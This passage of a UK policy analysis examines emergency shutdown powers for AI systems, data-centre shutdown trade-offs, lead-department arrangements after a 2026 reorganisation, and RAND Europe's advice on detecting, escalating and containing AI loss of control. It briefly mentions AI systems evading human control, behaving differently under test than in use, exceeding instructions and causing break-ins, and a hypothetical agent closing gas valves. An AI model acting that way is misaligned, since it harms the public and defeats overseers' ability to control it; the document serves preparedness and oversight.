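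Supporters of the clause had already answered the point about other countries. Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder, argued in the spring that the power would help when criminals used British data centres for cyber attacks, or when somebody was developing superintelligent AI in the UK. He said that "the UK is not truly sovereign on AI if it can't pull the plug" when the threat is on its own soil, but he did not claim that it could turn off AI everywhere.

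The two sides were partly talking about different systems, since the Cabinet Office was referring to models that would keep running abroad and Miotti to machines that British officials could physically reach and switch off.

### A system in a British data centre

Suppose a British software company sells an AI agent that helps gas networks control pressure. The agent runs in a data centre west of London. One cold evening it starts closing valves that should stay open, and two cities are about to lose their heating.

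The Cabinet Office's objection is weak in this case because the agent is running in the UK, the harm is in the UK, and stopping the machines would stop the harm. The case would meet all three parts of Sobel's definition, and ministers could order the agent's shutdown without closing the data centre. Clause 43 might let them give the same order if lawyers agreed that an accident could threaten national security.

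A shutdown could still fail if the company also ran the agent in Dublin. Online services often use several data centres so that they keep working when one fails. If officials turned off the machines near London, the company's software might send the gas networks' requests to Dublin within seconds, and the valves would keep closing. Ministers would need to give an order to the company as well as to the data centre. Lord Clement-Jones's amendment is better than Sobel's here because it would make the company prepare to stop the agent everywhere.

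Both versions deal badly with one of Miotti's own examples. A criminal group could rent servers in the same data centre, install a model that anyone can download, and use it to attack the gas networks. New clause 12 covered only systems that somebody had made available to the public or to essential services. The group would not have made its system available to either, so the attack would not have counted as an AI emergency.

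The criminals' system would have counted under Lord Clement-Jones's wording, because his definition included any AI system operating from a data centre. But the minister could direct the shutdown only of data centres or widely available AI systems. This system was neither, so the minister could only direct the shutdown of the entire data centre. The operator might offer to disconnect the criminals' servers instead, and the minister would be wise to accept, but a law should not depend on the operator suggesting this.

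### Hospitals and banks in the same building

Closing a data centre would affect everyone who used it. Suppose 40 organisations keep equipment there, including a bank and a laboratory that processes blood tests for five hospitals, and each has a backup elsewhere. If each backup has a 90% chance of working when the main system stops without warning, and the failures are independent, four of the 40 will fail on average. The chance that all 40 backups will work is only 1.5% (0.9⁴⁰).

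A failure at the bank might prevent people from paying for shopping until the next day. A failure at the laboratory might force doctors to treat patients without knowing their blood type or whether they had an infection. A minister would have to weigh these harms against two cities without heating, probably late at night and without a complete list of customers.

Shutting down a large data centre might cause large-scale disruption to essential services, which could itself meet the clause's definition of a catastrophe. Neither Sobel nor Lord Clement-Jones required ministers to show that a shutdown was necessary and proportionate, although clause 43 does. This is a surprising omission from a power described as a last resort, even though ministers could have added the test in the regulations and courts would expect them to act reasonably in any case.

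The rules on restarting could prolong the damage. Under both versions, a data centre could not resume operations until it had reported the incident and taken steps to prevent a recurrence. This is sensible for the machines that ran the AI system, but the laboratory could have to wait several days while engineers investigated another customer's software. The regulations should let unaffected customers restart as soon as officials are satisfied that their equipment is safe.

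Exercises would help more than anything else in the proposals. An operator that rehearsed a shutdown would learn which customers had no working backup, and could separate the AI machines so that staff could turn off only those. If the exercises raised each backup's chance of working from 90% to 99%, the chance that all 40 customers would cope would rise from 1.5% to 67%. Ministers could require exercises without taking the power to order a shutdown, and the exercises would also be useful after a fire or flood.

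### A system abroad

If the gas company's agent ran only in Oregon, new clause 12 would probably not apply, because it took its definition of a data centre from rules about essential services in the UK. Lord Clement-Jones's amendment would apply to the developer, but ministers would have trouble enforcing an order against a company with no staff or property in the UK.

A vendor-related direction could still protect the two cities by requiring the gas networks to stop using the agent. Engineers could then open the valves by hand. The Cabinet Office is right that people elsewhere could go on using the model, but that would not stop heating from returning to the two cities. Its sweeping dismissal of blocking access is hard to reconcile with the government's August amendments, which assume that cutting off a foreign product can make British services safer.

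The refusal is much more persuasive if the agent in Oregon is attacking gas networks that do not use it. The networks would have no service to cancel, and internet providers could block the agent's addresses only until it found new ones. No British shutdown power would help much, so ministers would need help from the American government. The Prime Minister presumably has this partly in mind when he calls for countries to agree that humans must always control AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

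The American government has already shown that a government can cut people off from a model when it has power over the developer. In the debate on 16 June, Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, referred to its recent decision to withdraw foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Fable 5. She was warning MPs about dependence on foreign technology, but the decision is also evidence against the claim that nobody can simply turn AI off, because it cut off a large number of people, including users in Britain.

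Dependence on AI systems is a problem whoever orders them to be shut down. Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, reported the argument that British firms also need to rely less on foreign technology. A gas network whose staff can no longer run it without its AI agent would be in trouble whether British ministers or an American official disconnected the agent. Before anyone takes a power to switch such systems off, the networks should practise running without them for a few days in winter, with enough engineers on duty to work the valves.

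## Who would plan for and lead the response

Gas networks probably won't run without their AI systems for a winter weekend unless someone in government organises it. Ideally, the same department would write the national plan for an AI emergency and lead the response. The government names that department in advance for most emergencies. It is much less clear which department would take this role for AI, and in July 2026 the Prime Minister abolished the one that had done most of the work.

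### How lead government departments work

Local services handle most emergencies in the UK. When one is too large or complicated for them, a lead government department co-ordinates the national response. According to the UK Government's *The Roles of Lead Government Departments, Devolved Administrations and Other Public Bodies* (2023), this department also looks out for new risks in its area, assesses them, tries to prevent them, and writes and tests the plans. The Cabinet Office chooses the lead department, usually the one that already sets policy on the subject. The Treasury, for example, leads on disruption to financial services. The lead can change during an emergency. In England, the environment department leads the response to major floods, and the local government department then leads the recovery.

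In the most serious crises, the Cabinet Office activates COBR and co-ordinates the central response, according to the UK Government's *The Little Amber Book Executive Summary*. The Covid-19 Inquiry wanted to abolish the lead department model for emergencies that affect the whole system and put the Cabinet Office in charge. Markson (2025), in *Crisis response handbook update sets out more prominent role for Cabinet Office*, reports that ministers refused, keeping the lead department for its expertise but giving the Cabinet Office a larger role alongside it. Under the revised handbook, the Prime Minister or a minister with delegated authority leads the response to such a crisis, with one senior official as principal adviser. If it is unclear who that official should be, the cabinet secretary fills the role until they appoint someone else.

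These arrangements have no statutory basis. The Cabinet Office says they rest on each Secretary of State's accountability to Parliament for their department's performance. Councils are legally required to assess their flood risk, but a minister who never plans for a national risk breaches only government policy.

### Which department would lead on AI?

None of the 46 types of emergency on the 2023 list is an AI emergency, although the government left out a few risks on national security grounds. For infrastructure, the list assigns lead departments by the service disrupted, whatever the cause, including a cyber attack or a major software failure. The lead department would therefore depend on what the AI system had damaged.

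Suppose several haulage companies use the same AI agent to schedule their lorries, and it starts cancelling deliveries on a Friday night. By Sunday, four departments could each have a claim to lead the response in England.

| Effect | Lead department |
|---|---|
| Supermarkets run short of food | Environment, Food and Rural Affairs |
| Filling stations run dry | Energy Security and Net Zero |
| Hospitals run low on medicines | Health and Social Care |
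| Queues turn into riots | Home Office |

Each department could deal with its own part of the problem. The health department, for instance, could move medicines between hospitals. But none of the four would have much reason to know how the agent worked, and they might all call the same few engineers at the company that made it.

Under the crisis handbook, the Cabinet Office advises the Prime Minister's office in such cases on which department should lead, and co-ordinates the response until there is a decision. This should prevent a long argument over who is in charge, but a department chosen on Saturday morning would not have written a plan or met the developer's staff. The handbook's example, a fuel shortage that leads to public disorder, would probably give officials more time than the agent would.

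If officials added a loss-of-control scenario to the National Security Risk Assessment, some department would have to own it.

### The science department's role until July 2026

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) had a team called the Central AI Risk Function. Lord Vallance, then a minister, told peers in February 2025 that it brought together policymakers and AI experts to identify, assess and prepare for AI risks. The team kept the AI risk register, which Jarvis later confirmed included loss-of-control scenarios. The Government Digital Service's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* encouraged other departments to send the team their own lists of AI risks. AISI, which tested the models, was also part of DSIT.

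DSIT therefore knew more about AI risks than any other department, but it is less clear that it had a plan for responding to them. In February 2026 a parliamentarian asked what mechanisms co-ordinated preparation across government for loss of control. Narayan replied that AISI was researching AI's ability to evade human control, and that a consortium was distributing up to £27 million for research into keeping AI systems aligned with human goals. He did not name a committee, a plan or a lead department. One may have existed, since ministers do not always answer questions directly, but naming it would have been the simplest reply.

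### The July 2026 reorganisation

Andy Burnham abolished DSIT in his first week as Prime Minister. According to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), AI strategy, public-sector AI adoption and AISI moved to the Cabinet Office. Telecoms, online safety and the Government Digital Service went to the enlarged Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS), and science and innovation went to the business department. The announcement did not mention the Central AI Risk Function, whose register includes the government's loss-of-control scenarios.

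Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, thought AI policy was the most fragmented area after the changes. Tom Loosemore, a co-founder of the Government Digital Service, noted that the business department would oversee AI "adoption and preparedness" as well as frontier technologies. "Preparedness" may only mean helping firms get ready to use AI, but a local emergency planner looking for the department in charge of AI emergencies could still reasonably have tried three. Ball also questioned how much of this work Narayan, the AI minister, would oversee from day to day, although Narayan now attended Cabinet.

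The Cabinet Office also gained an AI Taskforce. Lord Vallance chairs it and reports directly to the Prime Minister, while Narayan leads it, according to the UK Government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*. Vallance has advised ministers in a national emergency, as the government's chief scientific adviser during the pandemic. But the government launched the Taskforce to promote growth, improve public services and spread the use of AI, and the announcement did not mention emergency planning. In October, Narayan said the Taskforce was leading wider work that included resilience to AI's risks.

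Promoting AI adoption could conflict with leading the response to an AI emergency. Officials who have spent a year persuading hospitals to adopt an AI agent may be slow to tell them to stop using it. But they should also know which hospitals have it, and responders would need that information in the first hour.

The reorganisation also came at a bad time. A consultant who works with the government told Ball that he did not expect to get any work done before September or October. AISI disclosed the incident in its own testing on 4 August, less than two weeks after the Cabinet Office published the changes. There is no evidence that the move affected AISI's handling of the incident, but a larger one that week would have reached officials who were still learning their new reporting lines.

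In practice, the Cabinet Office is now the most likely lead for an AI emergency. It has AISI, the AI minister and COBR, so the people who understand the models work in the same department as those who run crises, which was never true at DSIT. But the Cabinet Office would have two jobs at once. In the lorry example, it would have to deal with the agent's developer while co-ordinating four other departments.

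### What Part 1 of the Act requires locally

Part 1 of the Civil Contingencies Act provides a legal basis for local planning. Category 1 responders must assess and plan for local risks, plan how to keep their own services running, and warn and inform the public. Councils must also advise local businesses on how to keep operating. Category 2 responders only have to co-operate and share information.

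England has 38 Local Resilience Forums and Wales has four. In an emergency, the police or fire service usually leads local co-ordination, and councils lead the recovery afterwards. If the lorry agent emptied the shops in Leeds, members of the local forum would organise food for residents who could not travel to find it. They would have no legal right to information from the company that made the agent, because AI developers and data centre operators are not responders.

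None of the groups active in this debate appears to have proposed making them Category 2 responders. Ministers would not need a new Act to do so, because the existing Act lets ministers add organisations to either category by order if both Houses approve a draft.

Data centres would fit this role fairly well, because each has a fixed location and neighbours who may depend on it. A forum could ask the operator how long its generators would last, which local hospitals used the site, and how quickly staff could isolate one customer's machines. The operator would have to co-operate, but it could withhold some sensitive information, and the forum could not order it to disconnect anything.

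Category 2 status would suit developers badly. The same model may be in use across the country, so 42 forums might put the same questions to a handful of people in California. One national body could more sensibly ask on behalf of them all. Category 2 status would also not work as a duty to report incidents, because a forum would not ask about a fault it did not know about. Nor would it oblige a developer to write an emergency plan. Only Category 1 responders have to do that, and they are public bodies such as councils, police forces and NHS trusts.

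### The review of the Act

The government must review the regulations that support Part 1 every five years, and it has chosen to review the whole Act at the same time. The Cabinet Office asked for views between 14 July and 4 October 2026. It said it still considered the Act a robust framework and would want clear evidence, including evidence of costs and benefits, before changing it.

Several of the questions matter for AI:

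- whether the definition of an emergency is right;
- whether any organisations should be added as responders, including operators of critical infrastructure;
- what effects, if any, have resulted from the lack of a legal basis for national planning;
- whether the triple lock on emergency regulations is still appropriate.

The document does not mention AI. It discusses cyber criminals, terrorists, floods and storms as threats to infrastructure, and asks about pandemics in connection with emergency powers. The omission is surprising in a review that will shape the Act for years, because ministers were warning about AI agents before the call for views closed. The questions are broad enough that respondents could still raise the subject, for example by pointing out that the definition leaves out accidents that damage only national security. Answers on national planning were limited to 250 words.

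Anyone with expertise in the UK's resilience system could respond, including CLTR and the other groups campaigning on AI emergencies. The government promised to publish its response within 12 weeks, by 27 December 2026, which should show whether respondents raised AI.

### RAND Europe's advice on loss of control

The British government already had some advice on AI emergencies from RAND Europe. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), which the government commissioned, covers how to detect a loss of control, when to escalate it and how to contain it.

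Somani and colleagues found no consensus on which AI capabilities could lead to loss of control or which warning signs were best for detecting it. Governments rely mostly on tests before release and on developers' own monitoring, with few independent checks. A model may also behave differently in a test than in ordinary use, and there may be no one monitoring an open model that people have downloaded and modified. Somani and colleagues recommended a shared definition of loss of control, standard tests, and better sharing of information, including about who is using large amounts of computing power.

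The shared definition matters because two officials could otherwise disagree about whether the same incident was a loss of control. RAND Europe's definition requires "unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences", whereas the broader description the Cabinet Office gave in October 2026 also covers harmless evasions of oversight.

On escalation, the study found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. It advised developers to write escalation procedures and practise them regularly, and governments to consider mandatory reporting and protection for whistleblowers. It did not settle on thresholds of its own, but a simple set might look like this:

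- if an agent has exceeded its instructions and staff have stopped it, the developer investigates and tells AISI;
- if it has entered another organisation's systems, or copies may still be running, AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) join the response;
- if it is disrupting an essential service, or nobody knows how to stop it, the Cabinet Office activates COBR.

Anthropic's break-ins in July 2026 would have reached the middle level. Thresholds like these would sometimes lead to unnecessary call-outs, but a few wasted evenings would do much less harm than a day's delay. The government already sets such triggers for other catastrophic risks. The UK Government's update on its response to the Covid-19 Inquiry describes plans that set out when the Cabinet Office should step in.

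RAND Europe was least optimistic about containment. Somani and colleagues wrote that firewalls and malware detection are essential but may not be enough, and that containment may fail altogether if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices. They wanted developers to prepare fast, flexible containment measures and do more research on methods, and governments to help protect model weights from theft. Much of this advice is for companies, so the government can follow its own part in full and still be unprepared if a developer does nothing.

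### The planned response capability for AI agents

On 12 October 2026, Narayan announced that the government would establish "a specialist capability to respond to major incidents involving agentic AI". It should be able to find out quickly what has gone wrong, contain the risks and support the people affected. The Cabinet Office is working on it with the NCSC, DCMS and AISI.

The choice of partners is sensible. AISI understands the models, the NCSC knows how to deal with network intruders, and DCMS is now responsible for telecoms. But Narayan described the work as "first steps" in developing plans. He gave no budget, headcount or start date, and did not say which of the four bodies would take command during an incident.

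Staffing will be harder than the announcement suggests. Keeping one person at a desk around the clock takes between five and six employees, allowing for holidays and sickness. A shift of four specialists would therefore need about 23 people, a sizeable share of AISI's technical staff. The government could instead have people on call at home, as hospitals do with consultants, or train NCSC staff to handle the first few hours. Either would be cheaper than building a separate team for emergencies that may be rare.

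Narayan seems to recognise that plans are not enough. In a speech the same day, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) recalled that early laws to protect children in factories achieved little because the state could not enforce them. Parliament created a factory inspectorate in 1833, with four inspectors for thousands of mills. Narayan called the inspectorate a modest beginning, insufficient for the scale of the problem. His own announcement is arguably also a modest beginning that falls short of what is needed.

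### Exercises

An exercise would be the quickest way to find out whether the plans work. The Cabinet Office's *UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2025) committed the government to annual national exercises on a wide range of risks. The exercises can be anything from a tabletop discussion to a full nationwide simulation.

The 2025 exercise, Pegasus, simulated a pandemic. It was the largest of its kind in UK history and ran over three main days, according to the Cabinet Office's 2026 progress report, *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan*. Every department took part, along with the devolved governments and local forums, and the early findings influenced a new pandemic strategy in March 2026. The government also intends to hold a national exercise on defending the UK at home during a conflict, and is reviving its old War Books.

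The government has not announced a national exercise for an AI emergency, and Narayan's October statement did not mention one. Officials may have held smaller exercises in private. CLTR wants leading AI companies to take part in regular tests. Their participation would be the most useful part of the tests, because the government's plans for an AI incident depend on what developers can do and how quickly.

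A first exercise could be small and cheap. Officials could bring together staff from the four departments, AISI, the NCSC and one developer on a Friday afternoon, give them the lorry agent scenario, and time how long they took to agree on who was in charge. They could then ask the developer to find every British customer using the agent. If that took until Monday, the exercise would have exposed an important weakness. A larger exercise could include the haulage companies and test whether their staff could still schedule lorries by hand.

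### Should national planning duties be law?

The Cabinet Office admits that people have long debated whether to bring national arrangements under the Act. Its defence of Part 1 is a good argument for doing so. It says that without legal duties, co-operation between local responders would be optional and might be inconsistent. That reasoning seems to apply as much to two government departments as to a district council and a water company.

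The abolition of DSIT adds to the case for a statutory duty. No law required any minister to take over the department's AI planning or to tell Parliament who was now responsible for it. A statutory duty would have had to pass to someone. It would also give MPs and local responders specific grounds for complaint if a department had no plan.

The case against naming the lead department in law is that the present system puts responsibility where the expertise is and can be changed quickly. The Cabinet Office says the system has been effective across many kinds of emergency. A law passed in 2025 that named DSIT as the lead for AI would have been out of date by the following summer. Drafters could avoid this by giving the duty to "the Secretary of State", as British laws usually do, but in law that phrase means any Secretary of State, so it would not settle which department had to plan for an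 AI emergency. Officials might also write plans to satisfy a court, which tends to make plans longer but no more useful.

Ministers have tried to get some of the benefits without legislation. The Cabinet Office promised in 2025 to publish detailed expectations for lead departments, which would have to explain in their annual reports how they were managing their risks. This would improve accountability, but a later government could drop the requirement without asking Parliament.

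A narrow duty would answer most of the objections. Parliament could require the Prime Minister to name a minister for each risk in the National Security Risk Assessment, to name a new one within a few weeks of any reorganisation, and to report each year on which plans had been tested. Departments would still decide how to plan. But the law would achieve little for AI while officials treated AI only as a chronic risk, because the Prime Minister would have no loss-of-control entry to assign. Ministers could add the entry and name a lead department without waiting for the review of the Act.
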